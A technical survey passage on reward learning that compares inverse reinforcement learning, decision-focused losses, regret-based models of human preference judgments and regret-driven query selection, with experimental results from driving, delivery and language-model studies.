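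*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy, a variant that handles random transitions, as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, training a reward model on example answers alone. For each candidate reward, the inner problem finds the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The outer problem adjusts the reward until that policy makes the example answers likely. The training objective is the negative of a Fenchel–Young loss in which Ω measures the departure from the reference model.

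### Finding paths on game maps

A 2022 experiment by Dalle and colleagues indicates how much a learner loses by having only target decisions. It compared the losses on maps in the style of the video game Warcraft II, with 80 maps for training, 100 for tuning and 20 for testing. A neural network predicts the cost of crossing each cell from an image of the map, and a shortest-path algorithm then finds a route from one corner to the opposite one. The gap in the table is the extra true cost of the chosen route, relative to the lowest-cost route.

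| Information in training | Loss | Average gap on test maps |
|---|---|---|
| True costs and best path | SPO+ | Almost zero |
| Best path | Fenchel–Young | Below 5% |
| Total true cost of each path tried | Cost, smoothed with random noise | 7% |
| Best path | Squared error between paths | Above 7% |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary decision loss. Training uses a score for each proposed path instead of a target, and an outside evaluator computes that score from the true costs. The method estimates a gradient by adding random noise to the predicted costs and observing which changes lead to a path with a lower true cost. The Fenchel–Young loss did better without any access to the true costs. It trains on the best path, which identifies the preferred route among many, while a score rates only the route that was tried.

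The method in the last row also trains through a smoothed version of the path algorithm, so training through the optimizer does not guarantee good decisions. Squared error gives the same penalty to every cell where the paths differ, regardless of the cell's cost.

The second row is the relevant one for learning a reward from people, and its result is encouraging. But the targets were exact shortest paths computed from the true costs, and a person drawing routes by eye would sometimes have drawn worse ones. The experiment also used only 20 test maps, which is too few to establish small differences between methods.

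### Learning costs from solutions alone

Sun, Liu and Li (2023), in *Maximum Optimality Margin*, treat contextual and inverse linear programming as one problem. In contextual linear programming, the training data contain features, constraints and true costs, and the task is to predict costs for new features. In inverse linear programming, the data contain optimal solutions instead of costs. Their method trains on the solutions in both cases and uses the true costs, when available, only to compute those solutions.

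The method does not run an optimizer during training. It uses the condition that makes a solution optimal. A linear program chooses amounts x ≥ 0 that satisfy Ax = b at the lowest total cost. Let B be the set of variables that are positive in the observed solution and N the set of those that are zero. The solution is optimal if every unused variable has a non-negative reduced cost, which is the amount by which the total would rise if one unit of that variable entered the solution and the others adjusted:

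ĉ_N − ĉ_B A_B⁻¹ A_N ≥ 0

Sun and colleagues require each reduced cost to be at least 1 but allow violations, and they minimize the sum of the violations plus a penalty on large weights. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The minimum of 1 rules out all-zero costs, which would trivially satisfy the original condition.

For the three plans, the reduced cost of A is the learned value of B minus that of A, since replacing B with A is the only possible adjustment. The loss therefore adds up 1 − (value of B − value of the alternative) over A and C, leaving out negative terms. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 1 + 1.1 = 2.1. The structured SVM takes the larger of the two terms instead of their sum.

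If some linear model satisfies all the conditions with a margin, the learned costs lead to exactly the right solution with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. The costs themselves may still be wrong. If no such model exists, the theory bounds only the suboptimality loss. Sun and colleagues conjecture that bounding the regret would need further assumptions about the linear program.

Regret was low anyway in the paper's experiments. These used a 5 × 5 road grid with 1,000 training examples and made the true costs increasingly nonlinear, while all the linear methods still fitted linear models. The paper's method performed about as well as SPO+ when the nonlinearity was mild and better when it was strong, although SPO+ also had the true costs. Ordinary regression did best when the costs were exactly linear. Otherwise its fit was dominated by very expensive roads, which no good route uses.

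More information about the objective does not always help, and it can mislead when people supply it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a survey in which customers state how much they value a product, each on their own scale. A method that fits the stated numbers has to explain differences in scale, even though the best choice does not depend on the scale.

### What a demonstration leaves out

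All these results support a "yes" for demonstrators who choose optimally. The first argument for a "no" concerns the base loss. SPO+ distinguishes serious errors from trivial ones because it contains the true objective. The structured SVM has only a distance to the demonstration, which can be the same for a harmless error and a fatal one, such as driving one metre to the left or right of the demonstrated line on a mountain road. In the three-plan example, A and C both count as one error, but A leaves the person 0.4 worse off and C only 0.1.

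Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing their distance so that nearby paths were also acceptable. They also suggest marking certain actions as poor choices, so that the learner avoids them by a larger margin. Both changes add knowledge about what matters to the distance. Adding all such knowledge would make the distance equal to the decision regret, but designers would then have to specify the reward they wanted to learn.

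A likelihood loss can penalize deviations from the demonstrations even when they cause no regret. Suppose a person likes a riverside route and a park route equally well and always takes the river route out of habit. Let w be the learned advantage of the river route. The loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.69 at the correct value of w = 0 and 0.05 at w = 3. Training therefore raises w, even though both routes have zero regret. If roadworks later make the river route worse by 2, a planner with w = 3 still takes it, and the person is worse off by 2 than on the park route. Given the true values, the SPO+ loss would be zero at w = 0 and would not push w up. Demonstrations from days with roadworks would correct the error, provided the person changes routes.

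An evaluation can easily reward resemblance to observed behavior, as in Ziebart and colleagues' test of their maximum-entropy model on taxi routes. They recorded 25 drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and tested on 7,403 trips. The model's most likely path shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The maximum-entropy model was clearly better at predicting what taxi drivers did, but judging whether its routes were better for anyone would require a measure of what drivers or passengers want.

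The objective that Zeng and colleagues use for language models has a related limit. If the reward model is flexible enough, every policy is the best one under some reward, so the policy with the highest likelihood is the one that gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers directly, has the same target. Any advantage of learning a reward must therefore come from restrictions on the reward or from how training behaves with limited data. Zeng and colleagues report better results than supervised fine-tuning with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, based partly on comparisons judged by ChatGPT.

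### The demonstrator as the benchmark

Decision regret compares a choice with the best available one, whereas feature matching compares it with what the demonstrator did. Suppose a person has never noticed plan C and alternates between plans A and B. Their average features are (0.5, 0.5), which are worth 0.5 under any weights that sum to 1, while C is worth 0.6. A learner that matches these features perfectly also alternates. If the true weights are (0.3, 0.7), B is worth 0.7, so the learner loses an average of 0.2 per choice compared with always choosing B.

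The learned reward can be even less accurate than the behaviour. Under maximum entropy, lowering the probability of C makes the demonstrations more likely, and negative weights on both speed and safety do this by making C the least attractive plan. Those weights would imply that the person dislikes both. If the weights may not be negative, the best fit is zero for both, which makes the learned reward useless for planning.

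Imitation does not always reproduce the demonstrator's errors. In another experiment by Dalle and colleagues, the task was to assign vehicles to jobs so as to minimize the cost of random delays. Exact solutions took too long to compute for problems with 50 or 100 jobs, so the models were trained on schedules from a search heuristic. Models trained with a Fenchel–Young loss found lower-cost schedules, on average, than the heuristic did. This is probably because the model used the same 20 weights for all problems, too few to reproduce the heuristic's errors on each one. Errors that follow a pattern, such as never noticing plan C, would not average out. Dalle and colleagues could tell that the model had outperformed the heuristic only because they knew the true costs.

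### A reward for other decisions

Many people who use inverse reinforcement learning want a reward that also gives good decisions in situations they have no data for. An incorrect reward that happens to give the right decisions on their data is therefore not enough for them. Swamy and colleagues list transfer among the method's main benefits, meaning that one can learn a single reward from several problems and then plan with it in new ones. Ziebart and colleagues rely on a modest form of transfer when they learn one set of road costs from trips to many destinations.

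Decision-focused learning does not guarantee transfer either. Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning* that many cost predictions can minimize SPO+, even though training uses the true costs. A prediction that works for one set of options may fail for another.

The two aims can conflict. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge a learned reward by how much value its policy loses under the true reward. They prove a bound on this loss with two parts that depend on the discount factor used in learning. With a high discount factor, the learner looks far ahead and many more policies are optimal for some reward, so a few demonstrations can lead it to the wrong one. A low discount factor avoids this but ignores distant consequences. With little data, the best decisions can therefore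 come from planning less far ahead than the expert does. A reward learned this way is fitted to the short-sighted planner used in learning, and another planner may do worse with it.

### When the answer is yes

As in the online bounds, the learner's decision regret is the expert's own shortfall plus the learner's shortfall from the expert. Abbeel and Ng's inequality bounds the latter if the reward is linear in the features. If the true reward differs from the closest such linear reward by up to δ in each state, each of the two returns can be off by δ/(1 − γ). Together this gives

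decision regret ≤ D_E + ε + 2δ/(1 − γ)

where D_E is the expert's own regret and ε is the distance between the feature expectations of the learner and the expert. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1, a tenth of the largest return that the linear reward allows.

When D_E and δ are small, reducing ε is effectively decision-focused learning, because inverse reinforcement learning then trains through the planner and lowers a bound on the true regret. This holds for the policy whose features match those of the demonstrations, in environments like the ones where they were given. The guarantee extends to the learned reward only if the system plans with it the same way as during training. For the structured SVM, the corresponding condition is that its distance is never much smaller than the true regret.

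The learner can estimate ε from its own behaviour and the demonstrations, but D_E and δ depend on the true reward, so someone still has to judge how far the demonstrated behaviour falls short of the best possible.

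## Can people's judgments of regret supply the missing loss?

People can often tell that a system has done badly even when they couldn't have demonstrated the right behaviour or written down a reward. They are judging the decision itself. If they compare two stretches of behaviour by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, their answers might supply the regret that nobody can calculate.

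### What do people compare?

Most work on preferences shows people pairs of segments, which are short stretches of behaviour such as three moves of a vehicle. The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns a lead of 0 into a probability of 50% and a lead of 1 into 73%.

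Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people compare regret instead. With V(s) again the highest return obtainable from state s, and Q(s, a) the highest after taking action a there,

regret(σ) = Σₜ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

If actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel. The regret is then the value of the first state, minus the partial return, minus the value of the last state.

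Suppose a van is five moves from its destination. Each move gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives a reward of 50, so the starting state has a value of 45. In one segment, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin that gives a reward of 1 and can be collected only once. In the other, it makes two moves towards the destination.

| | Detour for the coin | Direct route |
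|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Moves still to go | 7 | 3 |
| Value of the last state | 43 | 47 |
| Regret | 45 + 1 − 43 = 3 | 45 + 2 − 47 = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people choose the detour 73% of the time, and the regret model predicts 5%.

The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human feedback with whole trajectories partly because labelling short segments by partial return doesn't match human judgments.

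Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision and has positive regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the change in expected return as a third possibility. Like regret, it accounts for future prospects, but a lucky outcome also raises it.

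### Is a regret judgment a decision loss?

Zhao and colleagues' loss for learned dynamics contains the same term, V(s) − Q(s, a), weighted by how often a policy visits each state and action. So if people could put a number on the regret of each segment, we could compute the decision loss without writing down the reward, by averaging those numbers over a system's behaviour with the usual discounting.

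People actually give comparisons, which contain less information than regrets. When two complete plans start from the same place, the value of the best plan appears in both regrets and cancels. If a person prefers plan C to plan A, we learn that C is worth more, as we would from any preference, but not how far C falls short of plan B.

The learner adjusts the learned reward until the regrets computed from it predict the person's answers. The loss still measures predictive accuracy, in this case for judgments about decisions, so the learner doesn't minimize decision regret either.

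Training requires a planner because V and Q change whenever the learned reward changes. Knox and colleagues use successor features to avoid solving the whole problem at every update. For a fixed set of policies, they compute in advance how much of each feature, such as coins or brick road, each policy would accumulate from each state. Multiplying these totals by the current reward weights gives each policy's return, and the highest of these returns approximates V.

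### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments are enough to identify the optimal policies. Segments with zero regret rank highest, and the actions in them are exactly the optimal ones. The comparisons may not determine the reward itself, but choosing well in that environment doesn't require knowing it.

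Partial return lacks this guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one either loses 10 or wins w, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if w is 11 and worse if w is 9. In both cases, a person who compares partial returns without error ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, so a learner can't tell from these rankings which action to take. A person who judges by regret prefers the risky action when w is 11, even in a segment where it lost 10. Random errors would help a learner that assumes partial return, because their frequency depends on the size of the differences in return.

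A second problem remains even when errors are random. Adding a constant to the reward of every step shifts the partial return of all equally long segments by the same amount, so people's answers stay the same. But if a task can end early, the constant can change the best policy. For example, if the reward per move changes from −1 to +1, the best policy for the van may be never to arrive. Finally, the partial returns of single-step segments give no information about the discount factor.

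### The delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to judge how a delivery van was driven on a 10 × 10 map. Participants learned the rules as dollar amounts. Reaching the destination pays $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while a coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. Participants then drove the van themselves before each comparing 40 to 50 pairs of driving segments. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

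On answers held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave. Regret is the better model, but it leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. In pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more, which partial return cannot explain.

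The regret model also produced better policies. With groups of roughly 18 to 90 answers, it led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and regret usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help partial return, and without those its policies did worse than random driving. Regret also did better on 100 randomly generated maps where each model learned from simulated answers that fitted its own assumptions, so its advantage doesn't come only from describing people better.

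The game was designed so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out, so it is a reasonable test of whether people can judge regret without knowing the exact optimum. But the participants had been taught the reward, so the experiment shows how people turn a known reward into comparisons. It is weaker evidence about people who have to judge by what they themselves want.

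### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, methods that assume partial return ought to fail, yet they often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. A learner that assumes partial return looks for numbers g(s, a) whose sums over segments predict people's answers. If the answers come from regret, the numbers that fit are

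g(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. The learner mistakes it for a reward and plans with it.

Mistaking the advantage for the reward is harmless when the advantage values are exact. No policy can total more than 0 from any state, and only optimal actions achieve 0, so planning with the advantage gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Using the advantage can also speed up learning, because each value immediately shows whether an action was good. In 100 simulated environments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster with the advantage than with the true reward.

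Planning with estimated advantages as rewards can go wrong, because the comparisons don't determine the constant added to every estimate. For the van, leaving coins aside, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. Suppose the estimates are all 1.5 too high, making them 1.5 and −0.5. A van that simply takes the action with the higher estimate still drives to its destination. But a van that plans for the highest total goes back and forth forever, because each move away and back gains 1 altogether. If every loop instead has a negative total, the planner is biased towards ending the task, even when continuing would be better.

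Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which way would do better. They partly remedy the problem by including training segments that continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for every further step. This moves the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

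They interpret chatbot training the same way. Developers commonly fit a score to people's comparisons of single replies, then train the model to produce high-scoring replies, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a pleasing reply can make the rest of the conversation go badly. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for later turns. That interpretation only helps if the people comparing replies considered how each would affect the rest of the conversation.

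*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a closely related mistake that can be disastrous. In its setting, people value a state because of what it leads to, but the learner fits a reward to states alone. If people compare single moves from the same starting state, the learned reward is the value function V plus a constant.

Their example has a waiting state with reward 0, a preparatory state with reward −1 and a goal with reward M, after which the agent returns to waiting. Let M be 200 and the average wait 100 steps. Going round the cycle then yields (200 − 1)/102, or about 1.95 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the preparatory state is 10, because it leads to the goal. Under this reward, going round yields about 2.06 per step, but staying in the preparatory state yields 10. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward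 of −1 per step, the worst result possible. Using the advantage as the reward avoids this, because staying put is a bad action and so has a negative advantage. The 2023 result therefore covers a learner that recovers the advantage of actions, but not every learner that confuses means with ends.

### Judgments depend on beliefs

V and Q depend on the dynamics as well as the reward, and a person can work them out only from their own beliefs about the dynamics. Their regret judgments therefore measure regret in the environment they imagine.

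*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on the right of a grid. A person who believes leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right will approve of a move to the left. If the grid has solid walls and the learner assumes the person knows this, the learner will conclude that the person values the left edge.

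Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people compare bootstrapped returns instead:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V̂(last state)

Here V̂ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits r and V̂ together, and can tell them apart because r counts at every step of a segment and V̂ only at the end. When two segments end in the same state, V̂ cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards.

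They prove that if r and some V̂ together reproduce a person's comparisons in this way, then r also ranks complete behaviours as the person does. The proof assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences, and that the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue under one fixed policy and one fixed view of the dynamics.

In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one believed it could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. They made different choices, yet the learner recovered the same reward from both. The learner needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, eight times as many as the delivery study collected. Pairs that ended in the same state made learning faster, so it matters which comparisons people are asked to make.

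The method works only if people choose this way. The next table, adapted from Marklund and Van Roy, shows whether unlimited data would give a reward that ranks policies correctly in the real environment, assuming the learner knows the true dynamics.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
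| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The third row poses the serious problem for regret judgments. Someone who judges each action by what they expect it to do will approve of the robot driving into the left wall, even while watching it stay where it is. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return will rate the position where the robot ended up. If the task involves no chance and people's beliefs are correct, both ways of judging give the same ranking of segments that start in the same state. Experiments to distinguish them therefore need chance, different starting states or people with false beliefs.

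Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make the more basic objection that people may not know the optimal policy at all. They assume that people add up the rewards so far and then imagine the policy they are watching continuing unchanged. Their method shows each pair of segments to several evaluators and converts the share who prefer the first into a difference in value, so that 73% becomes a difference of 1. It then uses these differences to improve the policy directly. This is closer to a decision loss than fitting a reward is, because the evaluators judge the system's own behaviour. But it produces no reward that a planner could use elsewhere, and it measures improvement over the current policy without showing how far that policy is from the best one.

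### Can people be taught to judge by regret?

Designers could also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game. Displaying each segment's regret moved answers closer to the regret model, but calculating regret requires the true reward. Teaching ten people to work out regret themselves also affected answers in the same game. Another group learned the method in the delivery game and then judged a new game with different rewards. Their answers fitted the regret model no better than those of untrained people, and this regret-trained group reported more trouble concentrating than a group taught to use partial return.

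Changing the question was easier but had less effect. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift people's judgments towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did so in a version of the game with random teleportation, although the researchers had meant that question to encourage judgments by change in expected return.

The effects may be weak partly because people already tend to judge by regret. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the partial return model fitted the answers of people trained in partial return. None of the training addresses false beliefs, since participants in every condition were taught the rules of the game they judged.

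### Regret in training language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text. Its method, RePO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model.

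RePO defines the regret of a step o in an answer, given the text so far, as

V(text so far) − Q_μ(text so far, o)

where μ is the policy that wrote the answer. The definition in the delivery study assumes optimal behaviour after each action, whereas Q_μ assumes that the same writer continues. The difference matters when several models of varying quality wrote the training answers. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that a learner which treats all behaviour as optimal will put the results of poor decisions down to chance.

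The training objective includes a penalty, with weight α, for departing from the reference model π_ref. Under this objective, Kim and colleagues show that the regret equals

−α · log[π*(o) / π_ref(o)] + α · D

where π* is the optimal policy and D adds up how far μ diverges from π* over the rest of the answer. The first term is the quantity DPO already uses, and the second accounts for what the writer goes on to do. In training, the model being trained takes the place of π*. Nobody has to say what the best answer would have been, because the method infers it from the comparisons.

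The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method based on psychological findings about gains and losses. The models are versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The first two benchmarks give win rates in percent, judged by language models, and the other two give the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Benchmark | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
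| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 4B | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, often by a wide margin. Against KTO, which doesn't use regret, it wins four rows and loses four, so the gains over DPO are not good evidence that regret is what matters.

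Another experiment supports the idea more directly. It added 30,000 pairs in which a correct solution was labelled as better than the same solution with its end cut off. This raised the smaller DPO model's score on GSM8K by about 5 points and left RePO's almost unchanged. RePO apparently already treats an unfinished solution as worse, since the writer might still make a mistake.

No person judged regret in any of these tests. The general training set consisted of about 16,000 synthetic comparisons of answers from four language models. The mathematics set had about 69,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, so the ground truth came from an answer key.

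## Can preference questions be chosen by the regret they remove?

Without knowing the true reward, a system can't calculate the regret of its decisions, but it may be able to calculate how large that regret could be. It keeps track of all the rewards that fit what the person has said so far, treats each in turn as the true reward, works out how much a policy would lose, and takes the largest or average loss. A preference query is useful if its answer reduces this number.

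### Regret over the rewards still possible

Write regret(π, R) for the decision regret of policy π if R is the true reward. Regan and Boutilier define

maximum regret of π = max over R of regret(π, R)

minimax regret = min over π of the maximum regret of π

where R ranges over the set of possible rewards. If the true reward is in the set, a policy's true regret is never above its maximum regret. This holds without any assumption about which rewards are likely. A system that also has a probability for each reward can calculate the posterior expected regret:

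expected regret of π = Σ P(R | answers) · regret(π, R)

The probabilities come from a prior belief about what people want and a model of how they answer. If both are right, the expected regret is the average loss across people who would give the same answers, though any one of them may lose more. Because return is linear in the reward, the policy that is best for the average reward has the lowest expected regret.

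In the three-plan example, suppose the system's only information about p, the weight on speed, is that it lies between 0 and 1. To calculate the expected regret, suppose also that every value of p in this range is equally likely.

| Plan | Maximum regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.26 |
| B | 1 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Plan C is the best choice by both measures. Its regret is largest when p is 0 or 1, because B or A, respectively, is then worth 1 and C is worth only 0.6. The minimax regret is therefore 0.4.

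These figures are positive because C is also evaluated under rewards that would have led to a different choice. A decision has zero regret under the reward used to choose it, so both measures fall to zero if the set shrinks to a single reward, even if that reward is wrong.

### What one answer is worth

A person who answers correctly prefers B to A only if p is at most 0.5, and B to C only if p is at most 0.4. The next table shows what remains after each answer.

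| Query | Answer | Possible p | Plan chosen | Maximum regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | A | 0.5 to 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| "A or B?" | B | 0 to 0.5 | B | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| "B or C?" | B | 0 to 0.4 | B | 0 | 0 |
| "B or C?" | C | 0.4 to 1 | A | 0.2 | 0.03 |

"A or B?" leaves a maximum regret of 0.1 whatever the answer, while "B or C?" could leave 0.2. On average, "A or B?" reduces the expected regret from 0.16 to 0.01 and "B or C?" reduces it to 0.02. Both measures therefore favour "A or B?". (A system that may choose at random can do slightly better. After the answer "B" to "A or B?", taking B four times in five and C otherwise has a maximum regret of 0.08.)

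*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) applies the worst-case version of this rule to feedback in general. It selects the feedback that is sure to reduce the worst-case error most, whatever the data turn out to be. The options can include demonstrations in different environments.

In the last row of the table, a person gets plan A even after choosing C over B, because they might care only about speed and would then lose 0.4 with C. Their choice rules out only that they care mostly about safety.

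If the answer to "A or B?" is "B", the system can ask "B or C?" next. The second answer identifies the best plan for certain, but it may still reveal very little about p. If the person chose B again, p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. To narrow this range, the system could ask whether the person prefers A to an imaginary plan that scores 0.2 on both speed and safety. The answer would halve the range without changing the decision.

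### Finding the worst reward

A Markov decision process has too many policies and rewards to check one by one. Regan and Boutilier describe the possible rewards by linear inequalities, Cr ≤ d, where r lists the reward of every state-action pair. An inequality can express an expert's limit, an answer to a query, or a conclusion from observed behaviour. The inequalities enclose a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. For a fixed policy, regret is the largest of many linear functions of r, one for each rival policy, so its maximum over the polytope lies at a corner. In the three-plan example, the corners are p = 0 and p = 1.

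Listing all the corners would take too long, so Regan and Boutilier generate only those that matter:

1. A master problem finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of rewards.
2. A subproblem searches the whole polytope for the reward under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no higher than the master problem's figure, the policy is optimal and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the new reward to the list and returns to step 1.

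For the three plans, suppose the list starts with only p = 0. The master problem picks B, which has no regret there. The subproblem finds that B has a regret of 1 at p = 1 and adds that reward to the list. Against both rewards, the best choice is C, with a maximum regret of 0.4. The subproblem finds no reward that gives C a higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

The master problem is a linear program, much like ordinary planning with a known reward. The subproblem is much harder because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and solving it exactly was feasible only for small processes. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the subproblem much faster to solve, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. But this approximation can only underestimate the minimax regret, so the result is no longer a guarantee.

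### Asking only about rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries of the form "Is the reward r(s, a) at least b?" Decision analysts can turn such a question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so a person doesn't have to answer in numbers. The system sets b halfway between the current upper and lower bounds, so either answer halves the gap Δ(s, a) between them.

They compare two rules for choosing the state-action pair. One picks the pair with the largest gap. The other, the current-solution rule, picks the pair with the largest value of

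f(s, a) · Δ(s, a) or g(s, a) · Δ(s, a)

where f is the occupancy of the minimax-optimal policy and g is the occupancy of the policy that beats it by most under the worst reward. A reward that neither policy ever collects has no effect on the difference between them, so asking about it would not lower the regret.

The tests used 20 random processes, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 queries on average. At the end, the gaps still added up to 67.8% of their original length. The largest-gap rule cut them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The current-solution rule therefore led to better decisions while revealing less about the reward. It used no queries on most state-action pairs and up to eight on a few.

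Regan and Boutilier also compared minimax regret with maximin, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. In the three-plan example, after C is chosen over B, maximin chooses C because it is always worth 0.6, while A might be worth only 0.4. Minimax regret chooses A because its regret is never more than 0.2, while C's is 0.4 if p is 1. In the experiments, maximin policies had much higher true regret than minimax-regret policies.

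A larger test, with 900 state-action pairs, involved allocating computing resources between two servers. After 200 queries, which covered only 12% of the pairs, minimax regret and true regret were both almost zero. In all these tests, a program answered the queries without error, using a reward that the researchers had generated. Real people may confuse immediate reward with later value, so Regan and Boutilier suggest asking them to compare whole trajectories, or summaries that count the important events in each trajectory.

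Finding a good policy took fewer queries than proving that it was good. In the random processes, the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 queries, but minimax regret had not yet reached zero. A system that accepts a small risk can stop sooner. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) considers a person who chooses among several alternatives by judging how many times better one is than another. The method compares the current leader with its strongest rivals, and can stop once there is at most a 10% chance that choosing the leader loses more than 5%.

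In simulations that allowed at most 2n comparisons beyond the initial ones, this stopping rule avoided 11 to 36% of those additional comparisons. Among the runs it stopped, at most 9.5% had losses above 5%. The calculated probability is only as accurate as its assumptions about the size of people's errors.

### Learning the weights or learning the behaviour

Most work on preference queries for robots assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and many methods choose queries by how much they reveal about the weights. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for such methods, describe the leading rule as maximizing mutual information:

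information gain = (entropy of the weights now) − (expected entropy after the answer)

Entropy measures how spread out the system's beliefs are. The rule treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, whether or not it affects what the robot does.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose queries by regret instead. They take two possible weight vectors, plan the best path for each, and calculate how badly each path would do if the other vector were the true one. The score of the pair is

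P(w₁) · P(w₂) · [regret of path 1 under w₂ + regret of path 2 under w₁]

and the robot asks the person to choose between the two paths with the highest score. For the three plans, with p uniform, the rule picks p = 0 and p = 1 and therefore asks "A or B?".

They compared this rule with an information-based one over ten queries in three simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 200 times. They measured the error in the weights and the path error, which is the true cost of the learned path relative to the best one.

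- In a driving task with four features, both rules led to about equally good driving after ten queries, although the regret rule improved faster between the second and eighth. The information rule learned the weights more accurately.
- In a version with more features, the regret rule brought the mean and median path errors close to zero by the eighth query. The information rule made little progress after the sixth, and its median error ended at about 5%.
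- In the last task, a robot had to cross a space with 18 areas that a user wanted it to seek or avoid. The regret rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five queries. With the information rule, the mean error was still about 15% after eight. Both rules learned the weights equally badly.

The regret queries were also easier to answer in the driving tasks. In the four-feature task, the simulated users chose the truly better path with an average probability of 0.94 for regret queries and 0.84 for information queries. Paths that differ greatly in regret also differ greatly in value, so people are less likely to confuse them. No real users took part, and Wilde and colleagues recommend testing this with people.

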